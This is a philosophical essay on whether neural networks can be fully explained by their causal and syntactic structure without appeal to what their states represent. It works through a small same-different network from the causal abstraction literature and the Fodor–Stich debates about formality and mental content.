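# Whether Neural Networks Can Be Explained by Syntactic and Causal Structure Without Semantic Content

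## Computation, meaning and causal structure in a small network

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Such networks classify images, play Go and produce the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers choose how the units connect, but they don't write the rules the network follows. Instead, a training procedure adjusts the connection strengths until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Anyone who has the trained network can read every number in it, but will usually learn very little from those numbers about how it works. Interpretability research tries to explain how such networks work. Its best-known branch is mechanistic interpretability, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines as the search for the causal mechanisms that produce a network's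 behaviour.

Explanations from this research tend to refer to meaning. For example, a researcher might report that one pattern of activity represents a dog's head and another the Golden Gate Bridge. Yet the network only multiplies, adds and compares numbers, and no step of that arithmetic depends on what a number stands for. Philosophers faced the same puzzle decades ago with digital computers and minds, asking what the meanings of symbols could explain if a machine manipulates the symbols by their shapes alone. For neural networks, the dispute is over whether a full account of how the parts of a network depend on one another explains it completely, or whether a complete explanation must also include what those parts represent.

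### Units, features and what they stand for

The units of a network are usually arranged in layers. Each unit has a number called its activation, and each connection between units has a number called its weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, a unit generally computes its activation by multiplying each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adding the products, and applying a fixed function to the total. The input layer's activations come from outside the network, hidden layers do the intermediate computation, and the output layer holds the result. Training changes the weights, but in ordinary use they stay fixed and only the activations vary from one input to the next.

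Single units often explain a network's activity poorly, because one unit can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore analyse the activity into *features*. A feature may be a single unit, but is more often a direction in activation space. In a layer of four units, the activations are the coordinates of a point in a four-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a particular mixture of the four. A *circuit* is a subnetwork that accounts for a given behaviour (see Davies and Khakzar, 2024, *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*).

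The word "feature" is ambiguous in interpretability research. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post that applies the philosophy of cognitive science to interpretability, Williams quotes two influential papers. In one, "features are connected by weights", which places features inside the network. In the other, examples of features include the colour red and a dog snout, which weights cannot connect. Williams resolves this with philosophers' distinction between the *vehicle* of a representation and its *content*. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, such as a pattern of activations, and the content is what that state represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the territory is the content. It seems best to keep "feature" for the thing inside the network and to call the words a researcher attaches to it, such as "dog snout",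 its *feature label*.

A state with content represents the world as being a certain way, so it can be wrong. A map, for example, misrepresents the world if it shows a bridge where there is none. Considered only as ink on paper, the marks on the map are neither accurate nor inaccurate.

For symbols, the corresponding distinction is between syntax and semantics. A program can derive "Q" from the strings "P" and "if P then Q" by matching shapes alone. The shapes are syntactic properties, and they are enough to identify and manipulate the symbols. What "P" is about and whether it is true are semantic matters. A neural network has no letters to match, so its closest equivalent to a syntactic property is an activation's value together with its place in the network. Philosophers disagree over whether this counts as syntax.

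Causal structure is the pattern of which states depend on which others, including what would happen if someone changed one of them. In an *intervention*, a researcher sets part of the system to a chosen value, lets the rest run, and observes the result. This approach to causation owes much to the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* compares their versions of it. Interventions are hard to carry out on brains and economies, but on a neural network they take only a line or two of code.

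### A network with four inputs

A very small network from *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) is enough to illustrate most of the argument. The network solves a task that psychologists have used to test abstract thought in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether both pairs show the same relation. Two identical shapes match two identical faces, and two different shapes match two different faces, but a pair of identical items does not match a pair of different ones. Humans and chimpanzees can learn the task, but pigeons have not.

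The network has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each of them 0 or 1. The first two stand for the shapes and the last two for the facial expressions. Two hidden layers of four units follow, and then a single output, which makes thirteen variables in all. Every unit after the inputs applies the same function, called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The first hidden layer computes

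h₁ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0)  
h₂ = max(x₂ − x₁, 0)  
h₃ = max(x₃ − x₄, 0)  
h₄ = max(x₄ − x₃, 0)

At most one of h₁ and h₂ can be above zero, so their sum is the size of the difference between the first two inputs. Call it a = |x₁ − x₂|. Likewise h₃ + h₄ = b = |x₃ − x₄|. (In the vocabulary of features, a is a reading along the direction (1, 1, 0, 0) in this layer's activation space.) The second hidden layer computes max(a − b, 0), max(b − a, 0), a and b. The output unit adds the first two of these, which gives |a − b|, and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

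final sum = |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)

ReLU then turns a negative sum into zero. An output of zero or less means "match", and an output above zero means "no match". The sixteen possible inputs fall into four groups of four.

| Inputs | a | b | Final sum | Output after ReLU | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs the same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | match |
| Only the first pair differs | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no match |
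| Only the second pair differs | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no match |
| Both pairs differ | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | match |

The paper prints the last two weights as +0.99, which must be a mistake. With a plus sign, two differing pairs give 1.98 and hence "no match", which is the wrong answer on four of the sixteen inputs. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), presents a fuller version of the network with a formula that subtracts these terms. Geiger's accompanying code, in *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, sets the weights to −0.999999.

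With inputs of 0 and 1, |a − b| is enough without the subtraction. The subtraction is needed in the fuller version, where each object is a pair of real numbers, so two pairs can both differ but by different amounts. If the differences are 0.3 and 0.8, |a − b| is 0.5, which on its own would be read as "no match". Subtracting 0.99 × 1.1 lowers the sum to about −0.59, which gives the correct reading.

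For the input (1, 1, 0, 0), every difference is zero, so all eight hidden units and the output are 0, which means a match. For (1, 0, 0, 0), h₁ is 1 and the other units of the first hidden layer are 0. The second hidden layer is then (1, 0, 1, 0), and the final sum is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means no match.

We can intervene on the network by running (1, 1, 0, 0) again with h₃ set to 1, the value it would have if the third input were 1 and the fourth were 0. The second hidden layer becomes (0, 1, 0, 1), the output becomes 0.01, and the reading changes to "no match" although the input has not changed.

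### One run, three descriptions

The run on (1, 1, 0, 0) without the intervention can be described as arithmetic. The description lists the inputs, the weights, the hidden activations, which are all 0, and the output, which is also 0. It leaves out no number, and anyone who has all the weights can do the same for any input.

A second description leaves out most of the numbers and keeps a pattern. Geiger and colleagues write it as a logic circuit with three XNOR gates, each of which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. The first gate compares A₁ with A₂ to give B₁, the second compares A₃ with A₄ to give B₂, and the third compares B₁ with B₂ to give C. On this run A₁ to A₄ are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so B₁, B₂ and C are all 1. A dictionary links the two descriptions: B₁ is 1 exactly when h₁ equals h₂, B₂ is 1 exactly when h₃ equals h₄, and C is 1 exactly when the network's output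 is zero or less. The dictionary has no entry for the second hidden layer, which the circuit leaves out.

The algorithm also predicts the network's output under interventions. Setting h₃ to 1 while h₄ stays at 0 corresponds to setting B₂ to 0. The algorithm then compares a 1 with a 0 and gives 0, "no match", as the network did. Geiger ran this kind of check on the fuller version by copying internal values from one run into another, and the algorithm predicted the network's output in all 2,048 test cases. Causal abstraction is the general theory of when a simple algorithm and a network agree in this way. The letters A, B and C have no meaning here beyond their places in the pattern.

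The third description adds the meanings. In it, the two shapes are the same and the two faces have the same expression, so the pairs show the same relation. Together, h₃ and h₄ carry the content, roughly, "these two faces have the same expression". People explain children in the same way. If someone explains a three-year-old's success on the test by saying that she follows the algorithm, they seem to credit her with an inner state about the faces.

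Unlike the other two, the third description depends on what the inputs and output stand for. Geiger and colleagues stipulate that the inputs stand for shapes and faces and that the output stands for yes or no, and they set aside how inputs and outputs come to have contents. The hidden states then get their contents from their place between the inputs and the output. If we instead stipulate that the last two inputs code arrows pointing up or down, the third description changes, but the arithmetic and the algorithm stay the same.

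The neuroscientist David Marr proposed explaining any information-processing system at three levels: the goal of the computation, the representations and algorithms that achieve it, and their physical or software implementation. The network's arithmetic belongs roughly to the implementation level. Marr's middle level combines algorithms with representations, so it does not address whether a network's operations can explain it without reference to what it represents. Davies and Khakzar separate the two into "algorithmic interpretation", which concerns the operations a network performs, and "semantic interpretation", which concerns what it represents.

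### What "complete" could mean

Whether the third description is needed depends a good deal on what an explanation has to do, and people mean different things when they call an account complete.

A list of the sixteen inputs with their outputs is enough to predict every output of the small network, but few people would call that list an explanation.

Under Woodward's stricter account of explanation, which Geiger and colleagues adopt, an explanation should support answers to what-if questions, including questions about interventions. A list of outputs fails this test. A trimmed network without the 0.99 terms, whose final sum is just |a − b|, gives the same reading as the original on all sixteen inputs. But if both networks are run on (1, 0, 0, 0) and the last unit of the second hidden layer is forced from 0 to 1, the original's sum drops to −0.98 and its reading flips to "match", while the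 trimmed network still reads "no match" because nothing in it depends on that unit. The full arithmetic gives the right answer for both networks under this and every other intervention on their units. By Woodward's standard, the arithmetic is therefore already complete, both for this network and for the largest language model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues grant that "we already know all the low-level causal facts" about a deep learning model, but they object that those facts do not give people an understanding of the principles at work. Such understanding depends on the reader as well as the network, and the unlabelled algorithm goes some way towards providing it.

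Explaining success and error is a separate task. When the misprinted network with +0.99 receives (1, 0, 1, 0), where both pairs differ, it outputs 1.98. The arithmetic explains this output as fully as it explains any other, but it doesn't explain why 1.98 is a mistake. It is a mistake because the network was supposed to compare two relations. Someone who wants to do without content can fairly reply that we could write down the sixteen correct outputs and count the departures from them. That works well enough once somebody has fixed the list, but the task determines which list is right, and the natural way to state the task is in terms of shapes and faces.

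What counts as an adequate explanation also depends on how much it is meant to cover. Geiger and colleagues find it hard to see what more anyone could want than a causal account if the target is one exact input–output mapping, in one artefact, at one time. Researchers almost never have so narrow a target. They have seen a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do with new inputs, after further training, or on a task that nobody has defined precisely. The small network has only sixteen possible inputs, so the gap between observed and unobserved behaviour does not show. But people studying a language model, or a child who has passed the test with faces and now sees arrows, mostly want to know about the behaviour they have not observed. Williams and colleagues accept that an explanation good for controlling outputs may be a poor one for understanding how a system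 generalises, and that no single way of dividing up a network need serve every purpose.

That pluralism is sensible, but it does not settle the dispute, because the two sides can agree on a purpose and still disagree about content. Suppose someone knows the arithmetic of the four-input network and the unlabelled algorithm, and can therefore predict all sixteen outputs and the effect of any intervention. Would they learn anything more about why the network does what it does from being told that h₃ and h₄ represent whether two faces match?

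## The view that computation depends on form and not on meaning

The best-known reason for thinking that neural networks can be explained without semantic content predates today's networks and concerns digital computers. On the *formal-syntactic conception of computation*, a computer manipulates symbols according to their syntactic properties, such as their shapes, and not their meanings. Nearly all philosophers who model the mind on a digital computer accept this, but they disagree about what it implies for meaning.

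### How a rule about shapes can preserve truth

In 1879 the German logician Gottlob Frege published the *Begriffsschrift*, which turned deductive reasoning into the manipulation of written signs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the method, a logician specifies a formal language whose expressions are distinguished by their shapes. The logician may have an interpretation in mind, but the rules of inference are stated only in terms of the signs.

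One such rule lets us infer "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". A clerk who doesn't know what the strings mean can follow it as well as a program can. But we have to interpret the signs to see why the rule is safe. We can let P and Q stand for sentences that are true or false, and count "if P then Q", written "P → Q", as false only when P is true and Q is false.

| P | Q | P → Q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
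| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

The rule's premises are P and P → Q. Both are true only in the first row, where Q is also true. True premises therefore always lead to a true conclusion, whatever P and Q are about.

A bad rule can be just as formal as a good one. "Given Q and P → Q, write P" mentions only shapes, yet in the third row of the truth table both premises are true and P is false. For example, if the street is wet whenever it has rained, a wet street still doesn't prove that it has rained, because someone may have washed it. Nothing in the clerk's procedure shows that the second rule is worse than the first. Formalisation lets us run the system without using meaning, but we still need meaning to explain why anyone should choose one set of rules over another.

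Alan Turing's work in the 1930s connected formal rules with machines. An earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his basic insight as the idea that a machine can duplicate any operation sensitive only to syntax, which means that no human clerk is needed to carry it out.

### Fodor's formality condition

Jerry Fodor applied this view to the mind in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980, reprinted in John Haugeland's *Mind Design*). He began with a doctrine that he thought most cognitive psychologists already held, on which believing that Marvin is melancholy and hoping that he is are different relations to the same inner representation with that content. Fodor then added the *formality condition*, on which mental processes "have access only to formal (nonsemantic) properties" of these representations. An operation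 is formal if we can specify it without mentioning truth, reference or meaning. He admitted that this left the notion of formality intuitive and metaphorical. He also allowed for formal operations on things with no obvious syntax, such as the rotation of a mental image.

Fodor's examples came from the artificial intelligence of the day. Terry Winograd had written a program that arranged imaginary blocks on request, reported where they were and discussed its plans in something close to English. Winograd had set the computer's memory to what it would have contained if the blocks were real. By Fodor's account, all the program's beliefs were therefore false, and this made no difference to how it ran. Fodor also imagined a machine that answers a question about baseball by printing that Robin Roberts won 28 games. A programmer may interpret this as a statement about Roberts, but that interpretation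 has no effect on the machine's computations.

Fodor let psychology refer to content, but required that two thoughts differ in content only if the inner representations differ in form. Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta, not knowing that she is his mother. He courts her if the representation that guides him has the form of "Jocasta", but behaves very differently if it has the form of "my mother". Both representations refer to the same woman, so a difference in form can explain the difference in behaviour, but reference can't. The drawback of the condition is that it excludes every mental state that depends on how the world really is. Nobody can know something false, so a psychology that meets the condition can study belief but not knowledge.

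Fodor gave what he acknowledged was only a sketch of an argument for the condition. The instructions "if P is the case, do such-and-such" and "if you believe that P is the case, do such-and-such" require different actions when P is false but you believe it. Yet you would seem to *try* to follow both in the same way, since once you have done all you can to find out whether P is the case, you have nothing further to check. Fodor compared the instruction to act if P is the case, whether or not you believe it, with the advice to buy low and sell high.

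The sketch makes it plausible that truth can affect a mental process only through some inner state. It gives much less support to the idea that we must identify that state by its form, because the second instruction mentions a belief that P, which is identified by its content.

Fodor's more influential argument, from *Psychosemantics* (1987), starts from the fact that one thought often follows another in a way that makes sense given what they mean. People who reason deductively, for example, tend to move from truths to truths, and it is puzzling how a physical organ could do this. Frege's method shows that operations on the shapes of symbols can preserve truth, and computer science shows how to build a physical device that carries out those operations. If the mind is such a device, we can explain how rationality is mechanically possible without appealing to any kind of cause unfamiliar to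 physics.

This is an inference to the best explanation, and it did remove a real mystery. It shows one way a mechanism could reason well, but not that brains reason that way. The same hardware would run the second rule above as well as the first, so a syntactic machine reasons well only if it has the right rules. A computer can get them from its programmer, but the inference doesn't explain how a brain, which has no programmer, gets them.

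### What "sensitive to syntax" means

Philosophers have worded the central claim in several ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that it is not always clear what these wordings mean or whether they are equivalent. Three of them support different conclusions about content.

The weakest claim is that a computation has no *access* to meaning, so it runs the same way on any two symbols with the same form, whatever they are about and whether or not they are true. Fodor's baseball machine would print the same line if the record book were wrong. But someone can accept this and still need the line's meaning to explain why the programmer stored it, or why baseball fans trust the machine.

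The claim that computation proceeds *in virtue of* syntax is also a claim about which properties are causes. In a passage quoted in *Semantic Externalism and the Mechanics of Thought* (Figdor, 2008), Fodor compared a symbol's syntax to the geometry of a key, which determines which locks the key will open. This view gives some reason to suspect that meaning has no causal role, but the argument also needs the assumption that if a state's syntax is enough to produce an effect, its meaning cannot also be responsible.

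On the last wording, meaning can affect computation, but only as *mediated* by syntax. If someone stops wanting water and wants orange juice instead, an inner symbol changes form, and the person walks to the refrigerator instead of the sink. In his 1980 paper, Fodor also allows that representations "affect behavior in virtue of their content", as long as every difference in content comes with a difference in form.

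The word "syntax" is also ambiguous. Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, distinguishes formal properties, fairly brute physical ones such as shape, from syntactic properties, which a symbol has through its role among other symbols. A written and a spoken version of one sentence have the same syntax but very different forms. Two printed copies of "Dad is cooking" have the same form but may differ in syntax, depending on whether Dad is doing the cooking or being cooked. On this usage, we would have to find out how a brain state interacts with other states to know its syntax.

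The philosopher Stephen Stich agrees, arguing in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (Stich, 2011) that we are justified in assigning syntax to brain states only if some interesting set of causal interactions among them mirrors the formal relations among abstract syntactic objects. This correspondence is close to the dictionary that linked the four-input network to its logic circuit. If syntax is defined this way, a syntactic description is a kind of causal description, so an argument about symbols is relevant even to systems that contain no obvious symbols.

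### One premise and several conclusions

Stich found it puzzling that Fodor insisted on the formality condition while holding that psychology explains what people do by the contents of their beliefs and desires. If mental processes are not sensitive to content, it is unclear why the laws of psychology should be stated in terms of it.

Fodor replied, in a passage Devitt quotes, that Stich had confused two levels. It is roughly a law that tall parents have tall children, but the mechanism behind this law involves genes, and being tall plays no part in the account of how it works. In the same way, Fodor thought, psychological laws concern contents, and syntactic operations implement those laws. He added that people may reach the same psychological result through quite different computations. A law that covers all of these people would then have to mention the content they share, since they may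 share no syntax.

Devitt objects that appeals to levels can be too easy, because anyone could save any discredited idea by moving it to a level of its own. He requires that a higher level explain something the lower one doesn't, and that its properties depend on lower-level properties in an intelligible way, as pain depends on brain states. He argues that Fodor's view meets neither condition. The second is harder for Fodor to meet if psychology uses *wide content*, which depends partly on a thinker's surroundings or history. A symbol's syntax, as Devitt defines it, depends only on its relations to other symbols in the system, so it is hard to see how syntax could determine which lake or person a thought is about.

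Stich drew the opposite conclusion from Fodor's. His argument has two premises:

1. Any property that a psychological explanation properly cites must depend only on a person's current, internal, physical state. Two people who are exact physical duplicates must therefore share it.
2. The ordinary content of a belief can differ between exact duplicates.
3. So psychological explanations should not cite ordinary content.

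To support the second premise, Stich imagines a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of himself in a distant part of the universe. Both say "Eisenhower played golf", but Stich's belief is about the American president and his duplicate's is about a different statesman. One belief could be true and the other false, so we would ordinarily say that they have different contents. By the first premise, that difference is irrelevant to psychology.

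Stich introduces the computational picture in his proposed replacement for content, the *syntactic theory of the mind* from his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*; the argument itself does not mention computation. The theorist first specifies a class of abstract syntactic objects, then hypothesises that, for each person, some mapping links the brain states that produce behaviour to those objects. The mapping may differ between people. Finally, the theorist uses the formal relations among the objects to state generalisations about how the brain states cause one another and how they connect to stimuli and behaviour. Stich's official claim was that a serious science of psychology should not use our everyday notions of belief and desire. He noted that this did not imply that there are no beliefs.

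Much depends on the first premise, and Stich later acknowledged that he had offered little support for it because it had seemed obvious. Some critics rejected it. Others doubted the second. Fodor, by the time of *Psychosemantics*, accepted both and proposed that psychology use *narrow content*, which exact duplicates always share. He treated it as a function that takes a thinker's context and returns an ordinary, wide content. Stich and his duplicate have the same narrow content because each would be thinking about the other's statesman if they changed places. (According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Computational Theory of Mind*, Fodor gave up narrow content from the early 1990s onwards.)

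Stich replied that narrow content is too coarse, because generalisations about it would miss differences in the causal patterns of beliefs. Suppose a trusted friend tells both Stich and Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, that there is a fat cat in the room. They acquire beliefs with the same narrow content. But many sights and sounds that would have produced the belief in Stich could not have produced it in Keller, so the two states have different causal patterns and, on his preferred standard, different syntax.

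The example shows that the two ways of classifying states can give different results, but not which one psychology should prefer. If Stich and Keller would both now expect to find a cat in the room, a classification that groups their beliefs together captures a similarity that Stich's misses. Egan (1989) made a more general version of this objection. She denied that syntactic theories capture any psychological generalisations that content-based theories cannot, and argued that syntactic theories seem unable to capture a large class of regularities in behaviour that content explains easily.

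The philosopher Hartry Field later joined Stich in recommending that cognitive science describe the mind in formal syntactic terms. Both granted that mental states represent things but doubted that a science gains anything by mentioning this. For a time, Hilary Putnam also thought the science should be syntactic, but he gave content a place in how people interpret one another in everyday life. Such interpretation relies on rules of thumb and on judgements about a person's outlook as a whole, and Putnam did not expect it to become a rigorous science.

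John Searle used the same premise to argue against the computational theory of mind. As Schweizer reconstructs the argument in *The Elimination of Meaning in Computational Theories of Mind*, content is essential to minds and syntactic manipulation cannot capture it, so minds are not systems of syntactic manipulation. Schweizer agrees that syntactic manipulation cannot capture content but denies that content is essential to minds, so he sides with Stich.

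The formality premise cannot settle the matter by itself. Fodor, Stich, Putnam and Searle could agree on every step a computer takes and still disagree, because each combined the premise with a different view of what a theory of the mind has to explain.

### The charge that content does no causal work

If syntax drives the machine, what people want may not affect what they do, though most people assume it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the worry with a car's shadow. As the car moves, the positions of its shadow follow a stable pattern, but the shadow's position at one moment has no influence on its position at the next. Perhaps contents also follow one another in a stable pattern without influencing what comes next, because syntax produces the pattern, as the car does for its shadow.

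Fodor replied that syntactic activity implements mental activity, so mental states do interact in accordance with their contents. He compared this to tall parents having tall children, but the analogy is awkward for him. The parents' height doesn't cause the children's height. The same genes influence both, and a parent left short by childhood hunger still passes them on. Parental height therefore looks like a by-product of the genes, which suggests that content could likewise be a by-product of syntax.

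Interventions make the comparison more exact. Briefly erasing the shadow with a lamp doesn't affect its later positions, but changing a person's desire from water to orange juice changes what the person does. On Fodor's condition, however, this also changes the form of an inner symbol, so the change in form might fully explain the change in behavior. To test content alone, we have to hold the form fixed and change the surroundings. Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid, XYZ, that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. An exact duplicate there of a thirsty person on Earth would want XYZ rather than water, but would still walk to the sink. Wide content seems to make no causal difference in this comparison, though the comparison doesn't show that the same is true of narrow content.

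Figdor reduces the case against wide content to two premises. The first is that wide contents do not depend only on a thinker's intrinsic physical properties, which are the ones the thinker could have in any environment. The second is that only intrinsic physical properties, or properties that depend on them, can be causes. She replies that this argument assumes the structure of the brain is intrinsic, which we have no good scientific reason to believe. If the environment partly determines what kind of neural structure something is, two duplicates in different surroundings might differ in neural structure, and content could depend on that difference. Figdor concludes only that the computational model is compatible with wide content being a cause, and leaves it to empirical research to find out whether it is one.

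Figdor's reply is more promising for brains than for artificial networks. Biologists may well have reasons to classify neural structures partly by what they respond to in an animal's environment. An artificial network's weights and activations are numbers that we can copy exactly, and, as with the four-input network, they stay the same when the inputs come to stand for something else. Anyone applying the reply to artificial networks would have to explain why we should classify an activation by anything other than its value and its position in the network.

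### Burge's objection from scientific practice

Tyler Burge objects that the sciences of the mind don't describe it in formal syntactic terms. He wrote in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that "one will search textbooks and articles in perceptual psychology in vain" for purely syntactical structures. Perceptual psychologists identify a visual state by the shape, size or colour it represents. In one kind of model, for example, the visual system estimates an object's shape by combining prior probabilities for various shapes and directions of light with the pattern of shading on the retina. Burge accepts that psychology also needs descriptions of neurons, but he doubts that it needs a third, intermediate kind of description that mentions neither neurons nor what mental states represent.

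Field suggested that models like this one could assign probabilities to syntactic items instead of to hypotheses about shapes. The philosopher Michael Rescorla, who favours computational descriptions that mention content, replies that we have no reason to expect the revised models to explain as much.

In *The semantic view of computation and the argument from the cognitive science practice*, Calzavarini and Paternoster (2022) find two arguments in Burge's appeal to practice. The weaker one concludes that cognitive scientists should describe computations by their contents in addition to their formal syntax, which they find plausible. The stronger one concludes that cognitive scientists should use contents instead of formal syntax. They reject it because neuroscientists do use descriptions that mention neither contents nor particular biological mechanisms.

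Their main example is divisive normalisation, which divides one neuron's response by a factor that typically includes the summed activity of a pool of neurons. In a simplified version where the divisor is just that sum, a neuron with an input of 10 in a pool that totals 50 gives a response of 0.2. If a brighter scene doubles every input, the response is 20/100, which is still 0.2. Neuroscientists first used the model for responses in the primary visual cortex and have since applied it to smell and hearing, among other things. The equation is the same whether its variables stand for visual or auditory inputs, and different circuits may carry it out in different regions and species. The model also seems explanatory. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that normalisation is so widespread because, in many cases, neurons can transmit more information when the average activity of the population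 suppresses their firing.

Rescorla had already answered the claim that such generality is a virtue. He argues that the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model predators and prey, also fit some chemical and economic systems, but that this doesn't improve explanations of the animal populations. He grants that syntactic descriptions are useful to engineers, who want a blueprint that leaves out irrelevant hardware, but says that psychologists are not trying to build anything. Calzavarini and Paternoster respond that much of cognitive science is reverse engineering, and that a description free of content can lead researchers to look for the same computation in places they had not considered.

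Calzavarini and Paternoster seem to be right about normalisation. Burge may have described perceptual psychology correctly, but his point does not extend to all of neuroscience. Still, the example supports less than Fodor and Stich wanted. Calzavarini and Paternoster use "formal syntactic" broadly, for any description that leaves out meaning and that different physical systems could satisfy, and they concede that one might hesitate to call this syntax. Normalisation divides one number by a sum of others, which involves no sentences, grammar or rules of inference. Its success is therefore evidence for abstract causal descriptions without content, but hardly any evidence for symbols in the head.

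## The generalised formality thesis for neural networks

Like divisive normalisation, most artificial neural networks involve no obvious sentences or grammar. Connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks rather than symbol-manipulating programs, often deny that a network operates on syntactic structures. A program that infers "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q" has to find "P" inside the conditional, whereas a network has a list of activations, no part of which need correspond to a word or clause. If computing just means manipulating symbols by their shapes, it is unclear whether such a network computes.

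Connectionists gave up symbols, but Rescorla, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the computational theory of mind, reports that most of them still accept a "generalized formality thesis: computation is insensitive to semantic properties". This thesis keeps the formal-syntactic conception's claim that meaning doesn't drive computation but drops its claim that syntax does. In the 3:16 AM interview *Bayesian Models*, Rescorla himself calls the idea that computation is sensitive to syntax but not semantics "an ungrounded philosophical dogma".

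The older view still applies to the hardware. Nearly all neural networks run on digital computers, which store each activation as a string of bits and manipulate the bits by their form. But the bits for 0.95 are only a numeral for that number, whether the activation represents a lake or a chess position.

### Two identical networks in different surroundings

The argument for the thesis is short. In a simple layered network, the activations of layer n are

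hₙ = f(Wₙhₙ₋₁ + bₙ)

Here hₙ₋₁ is the list of activations in the previous layer, Wₙ contains the weights between the two layers, bₙ is a list of constants, and f is a fixed function such as ReLU. Language models have more complicated layers, but each activation is still a function of earlier activations and weights. If two networks have the same weights and receive the same inputs, their first-layer activations must be equal, so their second-layer activations must be equal too, and so on up to the output. Nothing in the equation refers to what the numbers stand for. (Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so two identical chatbots would also need the same random numbers.)

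Training works in the same way, as we can see by returning to Putnam's distant planet, where the lakes contain XYZ instead of water. Suppose engineers on Earth train a network to detect water from a camera reading x. To keep the arithmetic small, the network has a single weight w and outputs wx, and any output above 0.5 counts as "yes". Engineers on the other planet train an identical network to detect XYZ. Both networks start with w = 1, and the first training example in both places is a lake with x = 0.5 and a correct answer of 1. Both output 0.5, which is 0.5 too low. The training rule multiplies this error by the input and by a step size of 0.4, and adds the result to the weight:

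new w = 1 + (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 1.1

The rule uses the number 1 as the correct answer, whichever substance the engineers meant by it. If all the later examples also match number for number, the two weights stay equal throughout training. If both end up at 1.9, for example, each network outputs 0.95 for a lake with a reading of 0.5.

If training and use help to determine content, then 0.95 means that there is water in one network and that there is XYZ in the other. Now suppose someone takes the network from Earth to the other planet and points both cameras at the same lake. Both networks output 0.95. The one from Earth is wrong, because the lake contains no water, and its twin is right. (This could change if the new owners retrained the network or started using it to find XYZ.)

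The example supports the claim that, given the same activations and weights, a difference in wide content makes no further difference to what a network does next. Twins can't test the same claim about narrow content, because they always share it. Some philosophers who favour narrow content hold that the right formal operations determine or even constitute it. If they are right, it would be odd to call a computation insensitive to narrow content, since the operations it performs would determine or constitute that content.

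### Three claims under one name

People who call computation insensitive to meaning may be making any of three claims:

1. *The causal claim.* Content plays no part in the steps by which one state of a network produces the next.
2. *The identification claim.* We can say which computational states a network is in, and whether two networks perform the same computation, without mentioning content.
3. *The explanatory claim.* A complete explanation of a network does not need to mention content.

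The twin networks support only the causal claim, and they support it only for wide content.

Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, explicitly separates the causal claim from the identification claim. He holds that content always plays a part in making something the computation it is, and treats what computing processes are sensitive to as a separate question. Burge's example of the heart shows how a property can matter to identification without affecting the causal process. An organ is a heart, roughly, if its function in its normal environment is to pump blood. The blood moves according to pressure and the state of the valves, and would move in the same way through a physical duplicate that had no such function, but physiologists still identify hearts by their function. Rescorla makes a similar point about computers. A Turing machine's table of instructions doesn't mention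 meanings, but this leaves open whether we should identify the symbols it governs partly by their meanings.

The identification claim follows from the causal claim only if two systems perform the same computation whenever the properties that drive their steps are the same. This seems right for the two lake detectors if we describe them number by number, since both multiply x by 1.9. But researchers usually group many activation values into one state, and there may be several ways to do this. Shagrir, in *Content, Computation and Externalism*, adapts a case from the philosopher Martin Davies. One creature has a component that computes depth from the difference between its two eyes' images, and another uses a physically identical component for hearing. Shagrir argues that the two components could count as performing different computations, because the visual and auditory tasks could depend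 on different groupings of the same physical states. Anyone who disagrees needs the further premise that causal structure alone determines the right grouping.

The explanatory claim requires a different premise, that an explanation of a network need only mention what the network's steps depend on. Suppose someone asks why the detector from Earth was wrong about the lake when its twin was right. The steps were the same, so the answer has to include something else, such as that the engineers on Earth trained their network to find water. A defender of the explanatory claim can reply that the training history and the chemistry of the lake are causal facts too, and that we can state them without saying that anything represents anything. This reply is reasonable, but it appeals to facts beyond the network's own steps, so the causal claim does not support it. The defender has to show that facts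 about history and surroundings, described without content, can answer every question that people would otherwise answer by mentioning content.

In *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, Harbecke and Shagrir (2026) identify a similar gap in what they call the sensitivity argument, which infers that content is causally irrelevant from the premise that computation is insensitive to it. They argue that content can be causally relevant even if the premise is true. In *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, Rescorla (2012) rejects the view behind this premise, that digital computation is formal syntactic manipulation, and defends content's causal relevance with an interventionist theory.

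Some philosophers accept only some of these claims. According to Shagrir, Fodor and Egan both held in the mid-1990s that content plays no part in identifying computational states but does play a part in explanation. Stich held in 1983 that it plays no part in either.

### What could serve as syntax in a network

The generalised thesis is only a claim about which properties do not affect computation. Anyone who wants to explain a network without appealing to semantic content still has to identify its states by some other property, and it is not obvious which one.

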